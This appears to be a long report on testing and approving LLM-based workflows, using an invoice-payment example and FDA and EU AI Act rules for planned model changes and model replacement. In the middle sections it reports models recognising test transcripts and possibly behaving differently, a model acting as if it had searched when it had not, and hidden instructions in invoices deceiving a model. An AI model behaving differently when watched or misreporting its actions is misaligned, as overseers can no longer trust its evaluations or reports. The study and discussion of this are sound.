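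Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to combine evidence about components automatically. Each component has a machine-readable record of a safety claim, the measured value, the method, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. Software then applies rules to these records:

- When two models vote on an answer, the system can take the lower of their scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6.
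- When a chatbot's library of 8,000 documents with 95% factual accuracy gains 2,000 documents with 80% accuracy, the combined library gets the weighted average, 92%.
- One claim can depend on another. A score for finding the right documents counts only if the training of the search model finished properly.

The dependency rule is the most useful for workflow approval because it stops a company from relying on a result whose basis is missing. The numerical rules need more care. The weighted average describes the library, but if half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the material behind the answers is 87.5% accurate on average. Taking the lowest score would be wrong for a chain, because five steps at 99% would still score 99% even though errors can accumulate. Zhao doesn't suggest using the lowest score that way, but offers no rule for correlated errors, and the single case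 study uses illustrative figures.

The company should therefore base approval on tests of the whole workflow and use tests of the steps to locate faults. Without the step tests, faults can be hard to locate. Huo and colleagues point out that a wrong decision at an agent's step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

### Running the same case again

A language model can give different answers for the same invoice. If it processes an invoice correctly 90% of the time, it will get eight runs in a row right only 43% of the time (0.9^8). A supplier that sends the same kind of invoice every month would probably see a mistake within eight months.

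A workflow with an average success rate of 90% might always process 90% of invoices correctly and always fail on the other 10%. The company could then look for what the failed invoices have in common and send that type to a clerk. Another workflow with the same average might fail one time in ten on every invoice, which leaves no type to exclude. To tell the two workflows apart, the company has to run the same invoices several times.

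In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, to repeatedly test agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. They also ran three models three times on each task, first with the original instructions and then with instructions that stated more clearly what counted as success.

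| Model | Average success | Success in all three runs | All three, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

If Claude's chance of success had been 70.2% on every task, it would have completed only about 35% of them three times in a row. It completed 61.2%, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. The gains from clearer instructions are encouraging for workflow approval, because a company has to define a correct result before it can write a certificate. Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words was less dependable, making two smaller models more consistent but a third model less consistent.

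Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, five times each. All the models were inconsistent, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of large gains in accuracy. Many models also did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The company should therefore test with the exact prompt, as the certificate already requires.

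Published scores often don't show how much results vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 500 tasks run ten times each, notes that reported success rates too often come from a single run.

By running the same invoices repeatedly, the invoice company can learn how consistent the workflow is, but this doesn't increase n in the zero-failure formula. If it can obtain more invoices with known answers, it should spend most of its testing budget on those. It could then run perhaps 50 invoices ten times each to see whether the same ones keep failing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately. In a combined score, high consistency could offset broken payment rules.

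### Stored cases, shadow operation and staged release

The company can test the workflow on past invoices, on new invoices that it reads but does not pay, or on a limited number of real payments.

| Source | What happens | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored test cases | The workflow processes past invoices with known answers | Staff can repeat the test and include rare cases | Old cases may no longer resemble live ones |
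| Shadow operation | The workflow records what it would pay while clerks pay as before | The inputs are current and nobody has selected them | It leaves out the payment itself and how clerks respond to the workflow |
| Staged release | The workflow makes a small share of real payments, and the share grows if results are good | It tests the whole workflow, including the people | Mistakes cost money, and the first cases may be easier than later ones |

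Difficult test cases are useful for finding faults, but they are a poor guide to how often those faults will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares a method close to shadow operation with a stored set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply and measured how often it misbehaved. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts.

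Models can also often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify test transcripts, it flagged at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests but only 5.4% of real conversations. It flagged replayed conversations at close to the rate for real ones. This is a reason for the invoice company to use real invoices wherever it can.

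The replay method also produced large errors. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one type of misbehaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times as high, mainly because the test setup differed from the real service. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, the method's estimates were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues found these errors because they measured the same rates again after release. The invoice company should likewise record the error rate it expects and later check it against the actual rate.

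Shadow operation is also one of the FDA's options for confirming benchmark results in a clinic. If 200 invoices a day qualify for automatic payment, the invoice company could collect 2,995 cases in 15 working days. That period could miss suppliers who bill quarterly and unusual year-end invoices. Someone would also have to examine each disagreement between the workflow and the clerks, because either could be wrong.

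In a staged release, the company might start with automatic payments of up to $200. Good results at that stage may not carry over to $5,000 invoices, which tend to be longer. Each stage also has to last longer than errors take to surface. A payment matched to the wrong month's order may not be noticed until the supplier's next invoice arrives, so a first week with no detected errors is weak evidence.

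Managers will probably check the results every day and want to stop testing as soon as the results look good. This makes the usual limits unreliable, because each check is another chance to stop during a lucky stretch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a limit that stays valid however often someone checks it, and applies it to the chance that the next case will reveal a new type of failure.

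A similar problem arises if the company uses a pilot to decide which invoices to pay automatically. It might try ten confidence thresholds and pick the one with the best results, but those results may be due to luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts grade the answers that each candidate rule would release. The method tests all the rules together and, among those it approves, picks the one it estimates would automate the most work. The company decides in advance what risk it will accept of the selected rule exceeding its error limit.

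### Whether a narrow workflow is easier to test

One argument for workflow approval is that a narrow task is easier to test than a general model. The invoice company knows what a correct payment is and can sample years of invoices, while the developer of a general model can't sample uses that nobody has thought of yet. Rabanser and colleagues report results that fit this argument. Reliability improved moderately on the structured customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA's open-ended ones, although they caution that differences between the benchmarks may also explain the gap.

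The workflow still has to read open-ended text, and an invoice may include a handwritten discount, a second currency or a hidden instruction to the model. Failures can vary widely when people use an agent freely. Li and colleagues studied 5,001 real sessions with coding agents and used a language model to help sort the failures into 538 types. In repeated simulations, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. That is slightly more cases than the invoice company needs to show an error rate below 0.1%. But coding is a much broader task than paying invoices, and the number of types depends on how finely someone divides the failures.

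The company can limit the overall error rate even though, as the sceptic says, testers won't see every type of failure. The zero-failure formula doesn't depend on how varied the inputs are. A random sample of 2,995 invoices processed without error supports the 0.1% limit whether the invoices are standard forms or free text, as long as future invoices are of the same kind.

Random sampling gives much less protection against someone who chooses the input. A hidden instruction that would appear by chance in one invoice in a million can arrive every day once a fraudster learns that it works. Rare accidents are also impractical to test for. To show that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 payments, the company would need about 300,000 cases without that error, or roughly six years of invoices at 200 a working day. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead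 of larger benchmarks.

A narrow workflow helps because it restricts what can happen after a mistake. The program enforces its limits on payees and amounts whatever an invoice contains. Engineers can test those limits directly by trying to exceed them, without waiting for a rare invoice.

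## Agreeing in advance which changes keep the approval

The invoice company's test results apply to the workflow it tested, but the company will eventually want to change something. It can freeze the workflow, test and approve it again after every change, or seek advance approval for a list of changes and the tests each must pass.

Freezing keeps the test results relevant as long as the invoices stay the same. It also leaves every known fault in place, and it stops working if the supplier withdraws the pinned model.

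Reapproving the workflow after each change gives stronger assurance, but it can take so long that people put off useful fixes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median time of 162 days from submission to authorisation in 2024. A manufacturer that waited for each decision before submitting the next change could make about two changes a year.

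An advance plan avoids most of that delay. It resembles the standard change in ITIL. Staff have usually made a standard change many times before, but a plan may cover a change that nobody has tried, so the approver has to rely more on the tests.

### What the FDA asks for

In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans like the one it later cleared for UpDoc. These plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), and cover only changes that would otherwise need a submission.

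The agency issued its guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in 2025, on 18 August according to the law firm Knobbe. The FDA Group, a consultancy that is not part of the agency, reported that the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The main structure is the same. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August version as having three parts, which are also in the December text: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

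The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. In the December text, the FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A manufacturer might retrain its model on more data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients the device already covers. The manufacturer also has to state whether software will make the change automatically, whether every device will get the same change, and how often updates will happen. All the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

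The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the correct answers and keep the test cases away from the developers. The test cases should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining, and how the manufacturer will prevent overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training cases that don't hold elsewhere.
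- Performance evaluation covers the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- The update procedure covers how the manufacturer will install the new version, inform users, monitor results and, where possible, go back to the old version.

In the December text, the FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a plan allows each update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version before it. After five updates, the device could be five points less accurate without having failed a test, but a comparison with the original would reveal the loss.

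The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, the invoice company might plan to accept fainter scans and drop the model's instruction to flag unclear digits. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they could let misread order numbers through.

A plan for the invoice workflow could start with changes like these:

| Planned change | Test before it takes effect | Outside the plan |
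|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt to handle new invoice layouts | No harmful errors on 600 fresh invoices, and no new failures on the stored difficult cases | Letting the model decide which invoices a clerk sees |
| Accept scans from any scanner with a resolution of at least 300 dots per inch | Misreading rate within half a percentage point of the rate for current scanners | Photographs taken with a phone |
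| Add a rule check that sends more invoices to clerks | The rule works on planted cases, and no clerk has more than 60 reviews a day | Removing or loosening a check |

### Deviations and new submissions

FDA staff said in the webinar that if the plan's description includes a change, and the manufacturer has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance requirements, the manufacturer records the change in its own quality system and goes ahead. If either condition is not met, it has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, and in most cases it will need a new submission.

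The hypothetical cases in the December text show how strictly the FDA applies this. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan covers retraining to reduce false alarms, but the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. Advertising it would require a new submission, because the plan included neither the claim nor a way to test it.

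In another case, the change is on the list but the manufacturer can't follow the protocol. It retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answers). This also requires a new submission, even if the new standard is just as good, because the FDA agreed to the specific test in the protocol.

The FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. A device sold after a deviation is generally adulterated and misbranded, and the agency can ask a court to stop sales or seize the product. A manufacturer can skip a planned change, or make a separate submission for it, without deviating.

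The rule on failed tests is looser. The protocol should state that the manufacturer will record an "unresolvable" failure and not make the change. But Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted data file would be a fair reason to retest. However, the manufacturer investigates the cause itself, so it could find an excuse for every failure and keep testing until it passed. The invoice company should have someone outside the project decide whether a retest is justified.

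Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. In later submissions for the same device, the manufacturer summarises the changes it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The agency therefore has its best chance to catch a weak test before it authorises the plan.

### Uptake so far

Almarie and colleagues counted 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found a change control plan in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. US manufacturers included a plan for 17 of their 71 devices (24%), compared with 11 of 97 (11%) for manufacturers elsewhere.

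Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice. Timing probably matters too, since nearly all of these manufacturers applied before the final guidance came out on 4 December 2024 and had only the April 2023 draft. The count doesn't show how many of them have since used their plans to change a device.

### Fibresolve's second version

The company IMVARIA has used the change control plan for its program Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and when the scan is inconclusive they may need to order a surgical biopsy, which some patients do not survive. The FDA authorised the plan in 2024, along with the first version of Fibresolve.

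*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares that version with its successor. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 combines the original model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the program falls back on version 1.

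The plan required version 2 to meet the same endpoints as version 1. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with IPF whom it flags, had to be above 30%. Its specificity, the share of patients without IPF whom it leaves unflagged, had to be above 80%. Under the plan's non-inferiority margin, testing also had to show that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data.

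IMVARIA tested both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation. Specialists had made each diagnosis through discussion, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of the patients. The table also gives results for the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for. The patient counts were calculated from the published percentages.

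| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Specificity, all patients | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Sensitivity, thin-slice scans | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Specificity, thin-slice scans | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

Version 2 passed. Across all patients, its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. This rules out a loss of ten points but doesn't establish an improvement. The two versions disagreed about only ten of the 300 patients and, judging from the counts, version 2 was right about eight of them.

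Ten points is a generous margin when the old version finds only 41% of the patients with the disease. A new version that found 32% would be within the margin and above the 30% endpoint. It would probably have failed with only 83 patients with the disease in the test cohort, because the statistical tests require a result clearly better than the limit. A larger cohort would make it easier for such a version to pass, so a manufacturer with plenty of data should set a narrower margin.

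Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise and avoids the cost of a new clinical study. But the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients, and the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance how they will keep developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse. Using the set a second time probably does little harm, unless the company uses it to pick the best of many candidate versions. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison can't show how either version performs on scans from newer machines. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, acknowledge that the comparison is not a new independent validation.

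### Planned changes in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar idea. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification", and so requires a new conformity assessment, if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) says changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

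Several points remain unclear:

- The explicit exemption covers only systems that continue to learn. A workflow with a pinned model doesn't learn while it runs. The broader definition in Article 3(23) probably covers planned replacements of its model, but the Act doesn't state this directly.
- The documentation must describe the planned changes in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant. The Act doesn't settle whether "a newer model from the same supplier" would be detailed enough.
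- Read literally, the definition would allow a provider to plan a change of purpose, which the FDA excludes. It is doubtful that this was the intention, since the original assessment tests the system against its intended purpose.

The Act tells the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which may settle some of these points.

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the assessment, so it could write a vague plan, approve it and later rely on it to avoid a new assessment. An authority might object afterwards, but by then the changed system would already be in use. A company that wants its customers to trust such a plan should have someone independent review it first.

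Suppliers can also change a model without telling their customers. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that a company that builds a medical product on such a model carries the duties for a high-risk system but may have no contractual right to the information it needs. The company can't plan for changes it doesn't know about, so its contract should require the supplier to provide notice of updates as well as documentation.

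### A model that does not exist yet

Suppose the invoice company expects its supplier to release a better model next year and wants approval now to switch to it. The company can't describe how the new model will differ from the old one, because even the supplier may not know yet.

The FDA's guidance fits this case poorly. It says a manufacturer should describe how it will retrain the model, what data it will use and which parts will change, but a company that buys its model can provide none of this information. In the webinar, FDA staff said that the guidance applies to generative AI but has no specific recommendations for it, and they advised manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency first. UpDoc's plan doesn't mention replacing its conversation software. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for advice on suppliers' updates. Even the legal status of some purchased models is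 uncertain. The FDA Group describes a petition in which Mosaic Clinical Technologies asks whether a model that interprets images and text, sold for hospitals to adapt with their own data, is a component or a finished device.

The closest example in the December text is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer validated it with one camera, and its plan covers any phone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification, as long as the software still performs well enough. The device comes from another company and may not have existed when the FDA authorised the plan. The FDA therefore seems willing to accept a future component from a third party under some conditions.

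A camera is easier to specify than a language model, though. Engineers know which image properties affect the analysis and can measure them, and the software that interprets the image stays the same. Nobody has an equivalent specification for language models. Two models can accept the same inputs, cost the same and score equally well on a benchmark, yet respond differently to an instruction hidden in an invoice.

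The company could try to avoid this problem with a plan that specifies only the test, so that it may use any model that processes 2,995 fresh invoices without a harmful error. A plan that also specifies the permitted change would allow only the next dated version from the same supplier, with the same prompt, tools and payment limits, if it passes that test.

There is a reasonable case for naming only the test. The company cares whether it pays invoices correctly, and the model's origin doesn't directly affect that. An approver may also learn less from a named change than it seems, since even a manufacturer that retrains its own model can't predict every effect. A list of permitted models could needlessly exclude a better one.

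But when a plan specifies only the test, the test has to catch every fault that any future model might have. The company designed its test around the current model and ordinary invoices, so a new model could pass and still be much easier to deceive. When the plan specifies the change, the approver can at least ask what that change might break and add a test for it, or refuse the change if nobody knows how to test it.

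Letting the company try unlimited models also makes a pass weaker evidence of a low error rate. A model whose true harmful error rate is 0.1% has about a 5% chance of processing 2,995 invoices without a harmful error. If the company tried 20 such models, each on fresh invoices, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The plan should therefore limit how many models the company may try, or require a harder test as the number grows.

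A plan that specified only the test probably wouldn't answer the FDA's first question either, because "any model that passes" doesn't describe a specific change. The skin-lesion plan also has a pass mark, but it first limits which cameras qualify.

The invoice company can still write a useful plan for a future model. The plan should limit the replacement to one supplier and one model family, pin the new version, and leave the tools, rule checks and payment limits unchanged. It should require testing the new model on invoices that arrived after the model's release, and separately testing whether hidden instructions and false totals can deceive it.

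The company should also run the approved workflow and the new version on the same invoices and count how often their decisions differ. Where the two versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so if they agree on 99.5% of the invoices, the new version's error rate on that set can be at most half a percentage point higher than the old one's. In a set of 3,000, staff would have to examine only the 15 disagreements to see which version did better. The plan could require a new approval if the versions disagreed on more than, say, 1% of the invoices.

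Such a plan is reasonable for invoices because the payment program limits what any model can do. It would be much harder to justify for the part of an insulin app that listens to patients, where a misheard number can go straight into the dose calculation. An approver should see the replacement model and its test results before patients use it.

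## Replacing the model inside an approved workflow

Version pinning protects the invoice company's test results only as long as the supplier keeps the pinned version running, which may be little more than a year.

### How long a pinned version lasts

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its pinned version's name, gpt-5-2025-08-07. The pinned version and the general "gpt-5" name stop working on the same day, so pinning gives customers no extra time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pinned version dates from September 2025. Requests to a retired model fail with an error.

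Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before shutting down a publicly released model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. However, its schedule gives only three months' notice for several dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The invoice certificate should therefore include the actual shutdown date of the version it names. OpenAI publishes these dates in machine-readable form, so a program could check them daily and warn the head of accounts payable.

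Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of maintaining public access as the reason for retiring models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, but that doesn't let customers keep using them. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier can retire it, but it then has to provide the hardware and security.

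A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three faults in Anthropic's systems that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 without changing the interface customers used. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another put stray characters into the output. The invoice company could check for such faults by running 50 stored invoices every night. If a fault affected 16% of requests and spoiled one in ten of those, this check would have about a 55% chance of catching it on the first night and an 80% chance by the second.

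### What happened to applications when models shut down

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched code shared on GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. Kim matched 5,139 changes to official retirements, and 3,933 of them concerned models that had already shut down. After correcting the estimates with labels from two people who checked a sample of 300, Kim estimated that about 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date.

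The checkers classed 40% of late migrations as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of breakage. They found breakage in 63% of late migrations from Anthropic models, 29% of those from Google models and 19% of those from OpenAI models.

Kim attributes much of this difference to notice periods. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, only 13% of migrations were late. But developers had to rewrite code to leave that interface, which gave them another reason to plan ahead. For an early vision model, 97% of migrations were late despite six months' notice. Longer notice probably helps, but the company can't rely on it to prompt anyone to act.

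In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application had failed silently, catching the error from the missing model and continuing with a substitute result. One dog breed identification program returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The invoice program should instead stop and raise an alarm if the model doesn't respond.

Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a stored set of tests that check whether things that used to work still do. Some developers may have tested without mentioning it, and many open-source projects have few users to protect. Still, most of these developers apparently only changed the model's name in their code. The invoice company would lose the basis for its approval if it did the same.

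### Better averages with new mistakes

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, show why a higher average score is not enough to justify replacing a model. They ran each of 900 test questions 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance as a likely explanation.

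| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
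| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so an upgrade would probably change fewer results in a workflow that already gets 96% of its cases right.

When Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format, the drop in instruction following shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A person reading the answers might hardly have noticed these differences, but a payment program that reads the total from a particular field could have stopped working.

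Running each question once would have been misleading. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions across all their comparisons, but comparing a single answer from each model revealed only 87 of them. It also showed 88 other changes from right to wrong that were not reliable regressions.

The effect of an upgrade can also depend on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models judge the relevance of passages to search queries and compared the results with human grades. With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement on one set of queries from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a prompt that used a detailed marking scheme, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. These results support testing each new pairing of model and prompt.

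Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% for that replacement with the simple prompt. They describe this as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but agreement fell too much for that to be right. The fall fits if 28.0% is a share of all judgements, which would mean that the new model got wrong nearly half of the judgements the old one had got right. The rate was only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, so the company can't tell how much an upgrade will regress until it runs the test.

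### Trying to predict the regressions

If software could flag invoices with likely regressions as they happened, the company could send them to a clerk and test less beforehand. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested possible warning signals on six updates of small open-weight models. These included the new model's confidence and differences between the probabilities the two versions gave the same answer. No signal worked best for every task or update.

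On one set of multiple-choice questions, ranking answers by confidence rated a regression as riskier than an unaffected answer 82–85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That test included only questions the old model had answered correctly. Without information about which ones those were, the figure fell to 59–63%. A company processing live invoices lacks that information because it doesn't know which invoices the old model would have got right.

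Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This repaired some regressions but lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of three examples showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. They chose the signals after seeing the results. The method needs access to a model's internal probabilities and an old model that still runs, so it can't replace testing for a company whose supplier is about to retire the old model.

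### Moving a contact centre to a new model

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes a model replacement at Verint, which sells customer service software. Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was near retirement. The company has to make such a replacement about once a year.

The team began with 11 models that had passed internal checks on matters such as privacy, bias and cost. They dropped two because neither could consistently produce the required output format. A third, Qwen3-32B, had the same problem until the team added examples to its prompt. They then compared the remaining models on accuracy, refusals to answer, speed and style.

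A language model graded most of the answers, so the team checked its grades against human judgement. On Verint's own test set, the best automated grader accepted about 37.5% of the answers that people had judged wrong. A widely used alternative accepted 69%. Casey and colleagues included these error rates in their calculations, which made the uncertainty around each comparison wider but more accurate. They estimated that Qwen3-32B was 9.8 percentage points more accurate than the old model on that test set, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2 points. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve files.

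The written procedure is to reject a model whose accuracy measurably falls. In practice, the testers also rejected Gemma 3 because they couldn't show that it was better than the old model. These are different standards, and a company should choose one before testing. The tests were only in English, although the system supports several languages. The averages also don't show which questions the old model answered correctly and the new models got wrong.

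Chishti and colleagues propose that a company write its standard as a contract, with a separate threshold for each type of risk. For software that writes code, the contract might require 95% of database tests to pass, every output to have the right format, and no output to violate security rules. A "compatibility gate" would block an update that missed any threshold.

Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, but structured output often changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answer in extra data. The test was small and manual, and the researchers set the thresholds by intuition. One model passed a security test one day and failed it the next, which they took as a possible sign of a hidden update, but with so few runs it could just as easily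 have been chance.

### A replacement that passes on average

Suppose the invoice company runs its old model and a proposed replacement on the same 1,000 invoices. The old model gets 960 right and the new one 970.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 945 | 15 regressions |
| **Old model wrong** | 25 gains | 15 |

The models differ in accuracy on only 40 invoices. If they were equally accurate overall, each of the 40 would be equally likely to be a gain or a regression, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the company hasn't shown that the new model is more accurate.

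It may only need to show that the new model is not much worse. The new model is ahead by (25 − 15)/1,000, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error of a paired difference is

√(25 + 15 − (25 − 15)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0063,

or 0.63 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from 0.24 points worse to 2.24 points better. If the company allows a loss of up to one point, the new model passes this non-inferiority test, the same type of test that Fibresolve's second version had to pass.

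Suppose that 14 of the 15 regressions sent an invoice to a clerk unnecessarily, and each took the clerk a few minutes. The other regression involved a $4,800 invoice that named two companies in the same group, both with open orders for the same goods at the same price. The model picked the wrong company, every rule check passed, and the program would have paid the wrong account.

If the certificate forbids any regression that results in paying the wrong account, the replacement fails despite its 25 gains, because the company decided in advance that this kind of error was too serious to trade for a better average.

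One objection is that such a rule makes smaller tests easier to pass. A model that makes this error once in 1,000 invoices has about a 63% chance of failing a test of 1,000 but only a 10% chance of failing a test of 100. The certificate should therefore fix the number of invoices as well as the rule. Even if a model made no such errors on 1,000 invoices, its error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, so the company should also add test invoices that name two related companies.

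The rule could also keep a worse model in service. For example, two of the new model's 25 gains might be invoices on which the old model would have paid the wrong account. The replacement should still fail, but the company has learned that its approved workflow has the same fault. The company should send every invoice that names two suppliers to a clerk, whichever model it uses, and then test the replacement again on fresh invoices.

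### A requalification procedure

The company could requalify the workflow in six steps. It should write down the numbers before seeing any results.

| Step | What the company does | What stops the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Format and tools | Runs 100 invoices and checks every field and tool request | Output the payment program can't read, or a request for a forbidden tool |
| Paired cases | Runs both versions on 1,000 fresh invoices and all the stored difficult cases | The interval for accuracy includes a loss of more than one point |
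| Repeated runs | Runs both versions ten times on every case where they differed, all the difficult cases and 100 random others | A forbidden error in any run that the old version never makes on that case |
| Severity | Has someone outside the project classify every regression | Any severe regression, or more than five moderate ones |
| Shadow operation | Lets the new version process live invoices for ten working days while the old one pays | A severe error, or more than 60 reviews a day for one clerk |
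| Staged switch | Moves 10% of payments to the new version, then 50%, then all | Any severe error, which returns payments to the old version |

The first thing to check in a replacement model is its output format, because this is quick to check and often fails. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) consider format failures more likely than reasoning failures after an update. They write about chemical and other process plants, where a model suggests how to recover from a fault. They advise replaying recorded faults at every update and judging each answer by whether a separate safety check accepts it, not by how closely its wording matches the old answer. For invoices, the equivalent is to compare payments and ignore differences in the model's explanations.

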